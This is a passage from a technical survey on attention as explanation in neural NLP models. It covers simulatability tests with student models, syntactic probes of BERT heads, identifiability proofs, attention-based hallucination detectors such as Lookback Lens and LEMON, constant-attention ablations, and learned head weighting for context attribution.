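The table shows the share of test reviews on which the student and teacher agreed. Layer conductance and DeepLIFT are two other methods of scoring inputs. Layer conductance measures importance through the units of a hidden layer, and DeepLIFT compares the network's response to a text with its response to a blank input.

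| Explanation in training | BERT student, attention regularisation, 2,000 reviews | BERT student, multitask, 8,000 reviews | BiLSTM student, multitask, 4,000 reviews | BiLSTM student, multitask, 8,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 94.9% | 71.1% | 85.1% |
| Random tokens | 92.4% | 94.5% | 75.8% | 86.4% |
| Code for the prediction | 88.3% | 93.8% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| LIME | 92.6% | 95.0% | 77.1% | 87.1% |
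| Gradient norm | 92.4% | 94.2% | 77.3% | 86.9% |
| Gradient × input | 92.2% | 94.5% | 77.0% | 85.8% |
| DeepLIFT | 93.4% | 94.1% | 74.8% | 86.1% |
| Layer conductance | 93.5% | 94.7% | 79.5% | 87.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6% | 95.2% | 78.8% | 87.3% |
| Attention | 95.2% | 96.6% | 78.1% | 88.3% |

Attention ranked first for BERT students of two sizes, whichever way they used the marked tokens. For BiLSTM students, it was close to layer conductance and integrated gradients, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The BiLSTM in the table benefited from attention-based explanations despite having no attention layer, so attention regularisation, which might favour such explanations, can't be the only reason they help. Attention was still the best method for BERT students when Pruthi and colleagues marked 5%, 20% or 40% of the tokens.

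The BERT results are more convincing. If the teacher was also right on 93.5% of the student's test reviews, a student that agrees with it on 95.2% of them must share at least a quarter of the teacher's mistakes. With the BiLSTM and 4,000 reviews, attention raised agreement by 7.0 points, but random marks raised it by 4.7 and the worthless code by 6.3. The code probably helped because learning to predict its marks trains the student on the teacher's predictions a second time. Pruthi and colleagues concluded that such explanations do not outperform training without any, which holds for the BERT students in the table but not for this BiLSTM. Random marks are therefore a better baseline for multitask learning. Attention beat them by 2.3 points with 4,000 reviews and 1.9 with 8,000.

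Pruthi and colleagues also tried the design on 30 crowdworkers. Each person read 40 reviews that showed the teacher's predictions and had words highlighted, then guessed the teacher's predictions for 20 new reviews without highlights. Half of the reviews were ones the teacher had misclassified, so that people could not succeed by judging the sentiment themselves. On average, their guesses matched the teacher's predictions 69% of the time after attention highlights, 68% after LIME and 75% after random highlights, with no statistically significant differences. Treviso and Martins's volunteers had done much better with attention than with gradients, but they saw the selected words while guessing.

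### Learning which attention heads to use

In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) extended Pruthi and colleagues' framework so that the explanation itself could improve. They used the student model's progress to decide how to combine a Transformer's attention heads into one heatmap.

Their explainer first averages each head's attention scores over all positions, before the softmax, which gives one score per word. It then combines the H heads:

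e = softmax(λ_1 s_1 + … + λ_H s_H)

Here s_h holds the scores from head h, and the coefficients λ_h are non-negative and sum to 1. Fernandes and colleagues computed the coefficients with sparsemax, which can give many heads a coefficient of exactly zero.

Training alternates between two steps. First the student learns to reproduce the teacher's predictions and match its explanations. Then the coefficients are adjusted to help the student better predict the teacher on texts without explanations. The teacher never changes. The full procedure would train a new student after every adjustment, but that takes too much computation, so Fernandes and colleagues updated the same student one step at a time.

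On IMDb, the teacher was a small ELECTRA model, a Transformer with 48 heads. The table gives median agreement over five students.

| Explanation in training | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0% | 81.8% | 84.2% |
| Attention, equal mix of last-layer heads | 80.9% | 83.2% | 91.5% |
| Attention, equal mix of all heads | 83.0% | 85.7% | 90.1% |
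| Attention, learned mix of heads | 91.5% | 92.6% | 92.8% |

With a learned mix, students trained on 500 reviews beat students trained on 2,000 reviews without explanations. The gains were smaller on other tasks. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, the learned mix led the equal mix by 0.6 points with the smallest training set and by almost nothing with the largest. On a third task, predicting the quality of machine translations, the learned mix was best with 2,100 and 4,200 examples, but the size of the gradient did slightly better with 8,400. Integrated gradients also helped much less than in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments. Fernandes and colleagues thought this might be because they used all the scores instead of marking the top 10%.

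Only a few heads kept a coefficient above zero, and their position depended on the task. On IMDb with 500 reviews, weighting the heads by learned coefficients instead of equally raised agreement by 8.5 points, although the teacher's attention weights were the same in both cases. Averaging over all heads can therefore hide useful information in a few of them. The learned heatmaps were also more plausible. They matched the words that people had highlighted in film reviews better than the equal mix did, and nearly as well as the best single head chosen using human highlights.

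The coefficients do not show how much the teacher relies on each head. A head that carries information from "not" to "good" could be essential to the teacher's predictions, yet its scores might be useless for identifying which words matter. If two heads produce similar scores, the explainer can drop one without loss. On translation quality, replacing sparsemax with softmax lowered the student's correlation with the teacher from 0.86 to 0.74, below the 0.77 of a student without explanations.

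### Four designs compared

| Test | What the second model sees during testing | What it predicts | Can the explanation leak the answer during testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided MLP (Wiegreffe and Pinter) | Every word, without context, and the base model's attention weights | Correct class | Yes |
| Treviso and Martins | A few selected words, without their order (on SNLI, also the hypothesis) | Base model's prediction | Yes |
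| Pruthi and colleagues | The text alone, after training with marked tokens | Base model's prediction | No |
| Fernandes and colleagues | The text alone, after training with a learned mix of heads | Base model's prediction | No |

### Why a good student is not proof

A student can predict the teacher well even after learning from an explanation that is causally wrong. If the classifier from the earlier example recognises diabetes from "glucose" but puts its attention on "insulin", a student that learns to look for "insulin" will still match it on almost every record. Their predictions would differ only on records that mentioned one word without the other.

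Explanations can also help a student model by teaching it the task. In a preliminary experiment, Pruthi and colleagues used people as teachers and trained student models on 600 film reviews in which those people had highlighted the reasons for their ratings. The highlights raised the students' accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. Marking sentiment words evidently helps a student learn sentiment, and its predictions will then match those of any accurate classifier most of the time. Sensible highlights could therefore do well in this test even if they were produced without using the teacher model.

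Pruthi and colleagues compared their ranking with two measures that alter the teacher's input. Removing the words that LIME marked lowered the teacher's output by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.28 for attention, 0.17 for integrated gradients and 0.04 for random words. LIME did best on this measure, although it was among the least effective methods for training students, but it had an advantage because it fits its scores to the same kind of altered text. The comparison supports attention as an explanation for this BERT classifier, since the words it marked did affect the output, but this evidence comes from removing words rather than from training students.

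Some of attention's advantage as teaching material may also come from how easily Transformers can reproduce it. In the 2026 translation study, Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another Transformer to reproduce each kind of map from the source text and its translation. The more accurately it reproduced the most important words in a map, the more that kind of map had helped their student models, and attention maps were the easiest to reproduce. With mBART as the teacher, however, Value Zeroing produced the best maps. This method removes one word's value vector at a time and measures how much the representations of other words change. For German, its maps raised the BLEU score by up to 25.3 points, compared with 12.9 for attention, which put high weights on the last token of the source text.

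### Language models as the second model

The three designs date from 2020 to 2022, and their base models are small by current standards. More recent studies often use a large language model as the second model and replace attention weights with written explanations or named concepts. In *ConSim* (2025), a language model reads examples of a classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predicts the classifier's output on new texts. *ConSim* kept the safeguard of withholding explanations during testing.

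In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended those experiments and found that the language models mostly solved the classification task themselves. The classifier had got half of the test texts wrong, so always giving the correct class would produce 50% agreement. On several datasets, a language model that received only the task description and class names, with no predictions or explanations, agreed with the classifier more than 70% of the time, so it must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed the results only slightly.

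Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_0" prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that only named the predicted class, such as "surgeon". It outscored every real concept-based method because it revealed what the labels meant. Withholding explanations during testing did not prevent this, since the language model had already learned what the labels meant from the examples. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a baseline and testing on a larger share of the classifier's mistakes.

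Some researchers have gone back to supplying explanations during testing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model with the same architecture as the first and measures how much it improves on one without explanations. The paper also adds the highlighted words to the test inputs, so some of the improvement could come from leakage.

The result can also depend on how the second model uses an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applied Pruthi and colleagues' approach to question answering. It tested students on altered questions, which are harder to answer using an explanation that merely correlates with the teacher's answers. It also compared these trained students with a language model that read the explanations directly. When word scores were turned into sentences with a template, results from the two methods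 were weakly or negatively correlated, so explanations that helped the language model often did not help the students.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five language models of different strengths to predict how another model would respond to altered inputs. After that other model was trained to explain itself, its explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

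## What classifiers trained on Transformer attention can read from it

A Transformer has many attention distributions where a BiLSTM classifier has one, and more computation lies between them and the prediction. BERT's base version, which most of the studies below use, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. For a text of 128 tokens, these 144 heads compute 18,432 distributions. Findings for or against attention in a BiLSTM therefore can't establish what any of these distributions means.

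The effect of a given attention weight is also harder to work out in a Transformer. In the two-class BiLSTM, position t contributes exactly α_t (θ · h_t) to the sum that determines the prediction. Most Transformer heads have no equivalent of θ, because the layers above them are not linear. A large weight may also multiply a value vector so small that it adds almost nothing to the head's output.

### Weights on small vectors

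Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the vector that each position adds to a head's output. They wrote the output of one head at position i as

y_i = α_i1 f(x_1) + … + α_in f(x_n), with f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Here x_j is the vector that enters the layer at position j. The parameters W_V and b_V turn it into a value vector, and W_O is the head's part of the matrix that combines the heads. Position j therefore adds the vector α_ij f(x_j), whose length, or norm, is

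‖α_ij f(x_j)‖ = α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖

Suppose a head gives a full stop a weight of 0.8 and "waste" a weight of 0.2. If f(x) has a length of 0.5 for the full stop and 4 for "waste", their weighted contributions have lengths of 0.4 and 0.8. A heatmap of the weights would highlight the full stop, although the contribution from "waste" is twice as large.

In BERT, the length of f(x) typically varied by about 22% on either side of a head's average. The correction matters most for the separator, a token placed at the end of each passage in BERT's input. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, had found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to separators, whereas an even spread would give them about 1/64. They suspected that heads put weight on the separator when their usual function doesn't apply. For instance, in a head that links direct objects to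 their verbs, most words other than nouns put their weight on the separator. From layer 5 upwards, gradients indicated that changing the weight on separators hardly affected BERT's word predictions.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that a head can give a token a large weight but take little from it, because the vector the weight multiplies, f(x), can be short. A heatmap of the weights alone would miss this. For separators, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69, so the two tended to cancel out. Common words also tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones, with a correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length, but frequency had almost no correlation with the weights (0.06).

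They also tested both measures on a German-English translator by matching each English word to the German word with the highest weight or the longest weighted vector. They scored the matches by alignment error rate, which is lower when the matches agree more closely with human annotations. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with vector lengths. Two standard word-alignment programs scored 28.4% and 21.0%. This suggests that vector lengths give more plausible alignments, but agreement with human annotators doesn't prove that the lengths reflect the model's computation more faithfully.

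A vector's length is still only a rough guide to its influence, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out in the sum, and later layers may respond much more strongly to some directions than to others.

### Different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace had searched for different weights that left a BiLSTM's prediction nearly unchanged. In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved that on long enough texts, a Transformer's attention head always has other weights that give exactly the same output.

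The proof works by counting the equations that a change to the attention weights must satisfy. Suppose a text has n tokens and each value vector has d numbers. A change to the n weights at one position leaves the head's output the same if it satisfies d equations, one for each number in the value vector. One more equation keeps the sum of the weights at 1, so at least n − d − 1 independent ways of changing the weights remain. BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63. The new weights must also not be negative. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough change in any of these ways keeps them from becoming negative.

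For example, if three tokens have the single numbers 1, 2 and 3 as their value vectors, attention weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give an output of 2. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give the same output, as do weights of 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45. The later layers therefore compute the same results from the head's output in all three cases.

The attention weights of a two-class BiLSTM can vary even more freely, because its prediction depends on only one number, θ · h_α. By the same count, there are at least n − 2 independent ways to change the weights without changing the prediction, so alternative weights exist for nearly any text of three or more words.

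The proof guarantees that alternative weights exist, but they may be close to the original ones. If one token has almost all the weight, there may be very little room to change the weights. The 2019 argument against attention as explanation concerned very different weights, so the proof alone does not establish that argument's premise for Transformers.

Brunner and colleagues suggested removing the part of the weights that cancels out and examining the rest, which they called effective attention. It was identical to ordinary attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and diverged from it as texts got longer. With effective attention, the peak of attention to separators in BERT's middle layers disappeared, which agrees with the results from gradients and vector lengths. However, effective weights can be negative, so they are no longer shares of a whole. Naim and Asher designed their efficient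 attention to fix this, but it can also be negative, as the earlier counterexample showed.

*Attention is not not Explanation* had objected that a real attention layer might never produce Jain and Wallace's substitute weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) applies a similar requirement to Transformers, counting alternative weights only if the head could produce them from queries and keys. This is much stricter than accepting any weights that give the same output. If the keys stay fixed, a BERT head can change its weights at a position only by changing a query of 64 numbers, and keeping the output the same imposes 64 equations on those numbers. In general, the weights then can't change gradually without changing the output, although a very different set of weights might still produce the same output.

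Vector lengths and effective attention both describe the vectors at each position rather than the original tokens, so neither deals with the mixing of words. Brunner and colleagues found that the original token's contribution to its own position shrank in every successive layer of BERT, but usually remained larger than that of any other token. A learned mapping could often recover the original token from the hidden state, though less reliably in later layers. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) were more pessimistic in *LLMs Explain't*, reporting that hidden states had moved far from the original embeddings by the middle layers, and that attention maps still looked linguistically structured after they shuffled the embeddings or added noise. They gave no figures for either result. But a hidden state can point in a very different direction from its token's embedding and still identify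 the token, as the learned mapping shows. Their second result is a good reason not to judge attention maps by eye, but it provides little evidence about classifiers that researchers score against known answers.

### Reading grammar from attention weights

Clark and colleagues tested whether BERT's attention weights contain information about grammar. In dependency grammar, nearly every word depends on another word in the sentence, as "cat" depends on "chased" as its direct object in "the dog chased a cat". Clark and colleagues first treated each attention head as a classifier that needs no training. For each word, they took the other word with the highest weight as the head's prediction. They compared these predictions with a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word.

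| Relation | Best single head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Determiner, such as "the" | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Object of a preposition | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Although BERT's training never labels grammar, some heads were very accurate on one grammatical relation. No head was good at grammar in general. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, also found specialist heads in BERT and in RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind, but none that parsed whole sentences much better than a trivial baseline. Fine-tuning BERT on a grammar task or an inference task made no substantial difference. The researchers warned that reading attention weights directly may miss much of the grammatical information in these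 models.

Clark and colleagues got considerably more information by combining heads. They froze BERT and trained a probe on its attention weights to predict which word i each word j depends on:

p(i | j) ∝ exp(Σ_k (w_k α^k_ij + u_k α^k_ji))

Here α^k_ij is the weight that head k gives word j when it computes its output for word i. The probe learns only w_k and u_k, two numbers for each of the 144 heads. A second probe computes these numbers from the two words' GloVe embeddings, which are vectors that don't vary with context. Each score is the percentage of words that the method attached to the right word.

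| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the next word | 26 |
| Small network with word embeddings and distances | 58 |
| Word embeddings and the attention of a mostly random BERT | 30 |
| BERT's attention | 61 |
| BERT's attention and word embeddings | 77 |

For the third row, Clark and colleagues kept BERT's trained word and position embeddings but randomized its other parameters. The drop from 77 to 30 shows that the second probe needed attention patterns BERT learned in training. But this control is at a disadvantage because the probe can use the word embeddings only to adjust how much each head counts, so they can't help much if the heads are uninformative. The network that scored 58 used the embeddings directly, which makes it a stronger baseline, and the probe with trained attention scored 19 points higher.

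The first probe is also too small to memorise many words, and memorisation was the main worry behind Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. It had only 288 learned parameters and no information about word identity, yet it attached 61% of words correctly. BERT's attention weights therefore contain a lot of grammatical information, spread over many heads.

### Detecting statements that the context doesn't support

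Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, used an attention probe to look for statements in a language model's summaries and answers that the supplied document did not support. They suspected that a model is more likely to produce such statements when it attends less to the document and more to the text it has already generated.

For every head and every new token, they calculated a lookback ratio:

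LR = A_context / (A_context + A_new)

A_context and A_new are the average attention weights per token of the supplied text and the generated text, so the ratio differs from the total share of attention on the context. If 1,000 context tokens receive 80% of the weight and 50 generated tokens receive 20%, the averages are 0.0008 and 0.004, and the ratio is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.004), or about 0.17.

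The language model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 1,024 heads. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratio over a span of text and trained a logistic regression on the 1,024 averages to predict whether the document supported the span. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages in 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions. People who checked 70 summaries agreed with its judgement in 97% of cases.

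The scores are AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random supported span above a random unsupported one, so guessing gives 50%. To see whether the detectors generalised, Chuang and colleagues trained them on one task and tested them on the other. They used either the spans GPT-4o had marked or windows of eight tokens, which are more realistic because nobody knows in advance where an error begins.

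| Detector | Marked spans, tested on summaries | Marked spans, tested on answers | Windows, tested on summaries | Windows, tested on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 85.3 | 82.0 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 83.6 | 84.7 | 57.7 | 58.8 |
| Separate entailment model | 76.6 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 61.8 |

With marked spans, lookback ratios and hidden states performed about equally well. With windows, the ratios did clearly better across tasks, though their score of 66% was still modest. Within a single task, the hidden states did better on windows, scoring 95% to 97% compared with 85% to 87% for the ratios. The hidden states probably contain details that help on one task but don't generalise to another.

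The original hypothesis was too simple, because a higher ratio indicated a supported statement for some heads and an unsupported one for others. Detectors that used only one of these groups did worse than detectors that used the most informative heads from both. A detector with ten heads scored 71% on summaries, compared with 85% for one with all the heads. A user who looked at only one head's attention to the document could therefore easily misjudge whether a statement was supported.

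The ratios may also reflect how long the response is so far. In the example above, if the shares stay at 80% and 20% while the generated text grows from 50 to 200 tokens, the average weight on generated tokens falls to 0.001 and the ratio rises from 0.17 to 0.44. If unsupported statements are more common late in a response, a detector could use position as a clue. The comparison with hidden states doesn't rule this out, because hidden states also contain information about position.

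Chuang and colleagues then used the detector to improve the model's summaries. For each chunk of eight tokens, they had the model generate eight candidates and kept the one the detector scored as most likely to be supported. On a new set of news articles, the share of fully supported summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. This improvement does not show that too little attention to the document causes unsupported statements, because the method only selects among finished candidates and never changes an attention weight.

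### Reading attention outputs instead of weights

Researchers can also train a probe on the vectors that attention produces. The attention weights show which positions a head draws on, while its output also contains information from those positions. If a head puts all its weight on the last word of "the capital is Paris" and "the capital is Rome", its weights are the same but its outputs differ. Different weights can also give identical outputs. A probe trained on outputs can therefore detect a text's topic, while a probe trained on weights has to rely on how the head distributes its weight across positions.

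Chuang and colleagues compared lookback ratios with attention outputs on the harder test, which used windows and a change of task. Probes trained on the attention outputs of layers 24, 28 and 32, taken after each layer had combined its heads, scored 56% to 61%. Probes trained on hidden states from the same layers scored about the same, while a classifier trained on lookback ratios scored 66%. The extra content in the attention outputs did not help the probes generalise.

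One reason might be that each output probe used a single layer, while the lookback detector used all 32. Chuang and colleagues tested this for hidden states, but not for attention outputs, by joining four layers or pooling all of them, and the scores stayed below 60%. The comparison also omits detectors that use individual heads' outputs, which they cite. A strong signal in one head could be hard to detect once the layer has mixed that head's output with those of 31 others.

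### Detectors for models they have not seen

A detector trained on one language model's heads can't be applied directly to another model, because heads in the same position may do different things in each. Chuang and colleagues transferred their detector from Llama-2-7B-Chat to the 13-billion-parameter version by fitting a linear map between the two sets of heads. On marked spans, the transferred detector scored 74% on summaries and 78% on answers, compared with 84% for detectors trained on the larger model.

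In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the need for such a map. They compared the lookback ratios for one unsupported token across heads with the same layer and number in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and found almost no correlation (0.04). Their detector treats a text as a network of tokens joined by attention weights. It applies the same learned function to the heads of a layer regardless of how the model numbers them.

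They trained the detector on five language models and tested it on a sixth, holding out each of the six in turn. The table gives average AUROC for detecting unsupported tokens in summaries, answers and descriptions of data. LEMON has two versions, so some rows give a range.

| Detector | AUROC on unseen models |
|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 51.5 |
| Lookback ratios, after matching similar heads | 57.1 |
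| Token probabilities alone | 59.8 |
| LEMON with token probabilities only | 64.5 |
| LEMON with attention only | 64.6–65.6 |
| LEMON with both | 67.8–69.4 |

The lookback detector fell almost to chance, and a version of LEMON that depended on the order of the heads reached only 58.7%. Information about unsupported statements therefore carries over between models, but not in the same heads. Much of LEMON's success doesn't depend on attention, though. The probabilities that a model assigned to its own tokens were about as informative as its attention weights, and using both raised the score by 3 to 5 points over the probabilities alone.

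Bar-Shalom and colleagues also applied the trained detectors to ten other models answering questions without a supplied document. The detectors scored about 67.5% on average, compared with 53.8% for token probabilities. This is encouraging because both the models and the task were new to the detectors, but a detector with that score would still misrank about one pair in three. The tested models had at most 13 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on the largest current systems.

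### Replacing attention with its average

Probes like these show that attention weights contain information, but the model may not need it. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (Hassid, Peng and colleagues, 2022) measured how well pretrained Transformers work when their attention weights can't depend on the text. It tested BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa in two sizes each.

For each head, they averaged its attention matrices over many unlabelled texts:

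C = (A_1 + … + A_N) / N

They then replaced the matrix the head would normally compute with C, using the same C for every text. If a head gives the previous word 60% of its attention on average, every word now gives 60% to the previous word. Words still receive information from other positions, but the amounts depend only on the positions, not on the words themselves.

To measure the loss, Hassid and colleagues froze the Transformer and trained a classifier on the hidden states from all its layers. The classifier passes a learned weighted combination of these states through a two-layer MLP. They trained one classifier with the normal attention matrices and another with the constant ones, on six English tasks.

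Replacing every head's attention matrix with its average matrix lowered performance by a mean of 8% relative to the original score. Replacing half of the matrices made little difference in nearly all cases and sometimes improved performance. To select that half, each head was allowed to learn a mixture of its normal and average matrices, and the heads that relied least on the normal one were replaced.

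These averages hide large differences between tasks. Hassid and colleagues also report that no drop exceeded 20%, but their scores for the smaller RoBERTa fell by a third on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if sentences are grammatical. The table gives that model's results, including a control with all attention set to zero. The last column is the share of the score gap between zero and normal attention that constant attention closes.

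| Task | Normal | Constant average | Zero | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |

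An 8% drop seems small partly because the classifier does well on several tasks even without attention. On inference, constant attention closes only a quarter of the gap, so most of the benefit comes from weights that respond to the text. Constant weights close the smallest shares of the gap on inference and paraphrase, the two tasks that compare one text with another, though the paraphrase figure is uncertain because the gap is only 0.05 and the scores are rounded. Vashishth and colleagues had found a similar divide between tasks in recurrent models.

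The average matrices help explain why constant attention works as well as it does. In about 90% of them, tokens put much of their weight on themselves or their neighbours, and in about 40%, they put most of it on the separator or the special token at the start of the text. A fixed matrix can reproduce both patterns. If replacing a head with its average doesn't reduce performance, the task didn't require the details of that head's heatmap for a particular text.

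The result doesn't prove that the original models made little use of those details. Hassid and colleagues trained a new classifier after replacing the matrices, so it could learn to use whatever information remained, much as a BiLSTM can adapt when trained with uniform weights. The models also lost more on predicting masked words, the task they had originally learned. Log perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 1 to 1.5 from about 2 in the three smaller models. Hassid and colleagues attributed this to the models' specialisation in that task. They noted that it rose by only 0.44 in ELECTRA, which learns to spot replaced words instead, though ELECTRA also started from a much worse score. Even so, predicting masked words is closer to what BERT normally does than a classification task with a new MLP.

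Better models also lost more performance when their attention became constant. Hassid and colleagues suggested that these models may perform better because they use attention more. If that trend continues, the 8% average would underestimate how much newer models depend on attention.

### Replacing attention heads with programs

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced attention heads with Python programs meant to predict the heads' attention weights from the text alone. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, wrote each program from a summary of the head's strongest attention weights. A program might direct every word's attention to the first token, or every pronoun's to an earlier noun. These programs fall between a constant average matrix and the head's real computation, because their predictions can change with the words.

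Each program's score was the overlap between its predicted weights and the real ones, calculated by dividing the sum of the smaller values at each position by the sum of the larger ones. For weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and predictions of 0.6 and 0.4, the overlap is 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%. On simple children's stories, the best program for each head had an average overlap of 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The best program had usually been written for a different head, including for 96% of GPT-2's heads. A program that matches a head's weights therefore describes a common pattern, but may not describe that head's particular role.

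Hayes and colleagues then replaced attention heads in the models with the programs, starting with the best matches, and measured the effect on the models' own predictions without training a new classifier. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. When they used programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program in place of one that attends to the first token, replacing 5% to 10% of the heads raised it by more than 1,000%, so the pattern of attention evidently mattered.

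Removing the same heads entirely is a more informative comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama, removing heads did more damage than replacing them with programs, but in TinyLlama the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been removed or replaced. Hayes and colleagues think the first heads they replaced mostly put their weight on the first token and contributed little. Success with those heads is weak evidence that the programs captured anything the model needed. The evidence is better for the heads replaced later, where the programs did less damage than removal in all three models.

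### From grammar in the weights to grammar in the predictions

A constant matrix applies the same weights to every sentence, so it can't link a verb to its object in a particular one. If RoBERTa's attention weights contain grammatical information like BERT's, replacing them all with averages removes most of it. The replacement made no measurable difference to RoBERTa's score on part-of-speech tagging. Tagging depends mainly on the word and its neighbours, and the constant weights still supply both. But the grammaticality score fell by a third, so the information that varies from sentence to sentence was useful for that task.

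This still does not establish that the missing information was grammatical, since constant matrices also erase everything else in the weights that depends on the words. Clark and colleagues avoided the problem by making a narrower claim about what BERT had learned. They considered it an important finding if a head tracked a grammatical relation, even if the model didn't always use that head for a later task. To test whether a prediction depends on the head that links verbs to their objects, researchers have to alter only that head and compare the effect with that of altering a head that does something else.

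## Do attention weights predict what changes a language model's output?

Researchers can alter a language model's input text or its attention heads and measure how the output changes. This lets them judge attention weights without a second model or human labels. Under the ablation criterion, a passage influenced the output if removing it makes that output less likely. If attention weights explain what a model writes, removing the passages with the highest weights should lower the output's likelihood the most.

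### The ablation criterion

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, applied the criterion to models that write an answer Y from an input X. They divide the input into sources, which can be sentences or single tokens. A list v contains a 1 for each source that they keep and a 0 for each source that they remove. The quantity of interest is

f(v) = p(Y | X without the sources marked 0)

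We can measure a sentence's influence by removing it and seeing how much this lowers the probability that the model writes exactly the same answer. A drop from 0.5 to 0.05 means the sentence had a large influence, while a drop from 0.5 to 0.49 means it had almost none.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove a source by blocking attention to its tokens in every layer and head. Tokens in a Transformer affect one another only through attention, so this is much like deleting the source and leaving a gap in its place.

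A passage can support an answer without influencing it. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) give the example of a manual that correctly says a command works in an older version of a programming library. If the model learned this during training, it will give the same answer without the manual, so the manual gets an attribution score near zero.

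Trinh and colleagues tested four methods that score passages mainly by altering the context, none of which uses attention weights. They compared each method's ranking of passages before and after fine-tuning taught the model the information in the passages. In Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. They called such scores unfaithful because they think a supporting passage should keep its rank. But if the fine-tuned model no longer needs the passage, a lower score correctly reflects the passage's influence. Ablation, which removes parts of the context, is the right test for finding what changed the answer, but not for finding a passage to cite.

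### One coefficient per attention head

Measuring influence directly requires running the model many times for every answer. Using attention weights takes much less computation because the model already produces them. Researchers often average these weights over all layers and heads. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that this average predicted the effects of ablation well for some models and very badly for others.

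Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, is one of the difficult cases. In one example, it read a report of an American football game and answered that a player's shortest field goal was 21 yards, adding that his three field goals were 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 put high weights on exactly those three numbers. Two other heads put high weights on unrelated parts of the report, and the average over all heads was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token.

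Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore learned how much to rely on each head. They first calculate how much attention head h in layer ℓ gives a source s, averaged over the tokens of the answer:

A_ℓh(s) = (1/|Y|) Σ_j Σ_{i in s} α_ℓh(i, j)

Here α_ℓh(i, j) is the head's attention weight on input token i when the model generates answer token j, and |Y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The score of the source is then

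τ(s) = Σ_ℓ Σ_h θ_ℓh A_ℓh(s)

where θ_ℓh is the learned coefficient for that head. If all the coefficients are equal, the formula gives the same ranking as ordinary averaging. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the method AT2, for Attribution with Attention.

Suppose a model has two heads. The first gives a sentence about field goals 0.10 of its attention and a sentence about touchdowns 0.02. The second gives the field goal sentence 0.05 and the touchdown sentence 0.45. Each sentence's score is the sum of its attention weights, each multiplied by a coefficient for that head. With coefficients of 0.5 each, the touchdown sentence scores higher, at 0.235 against 0.075. With the same attention weights but coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1, the field goal sentence scores higher, at 0.095 against 0.063.

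To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues performed 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 examples, removing each source with a probability of one half. This required about 64,000 runs of the language model. For each ablation, they added up the scores of the remaining sources and compared the sum with ln(f / (1 − f)), where f is the answer's probability. They adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the two. Training began with equal coefficients, so any improvement over the average came from weighting the heads differently. After training, the method needed no ablations to score sources for new answers.

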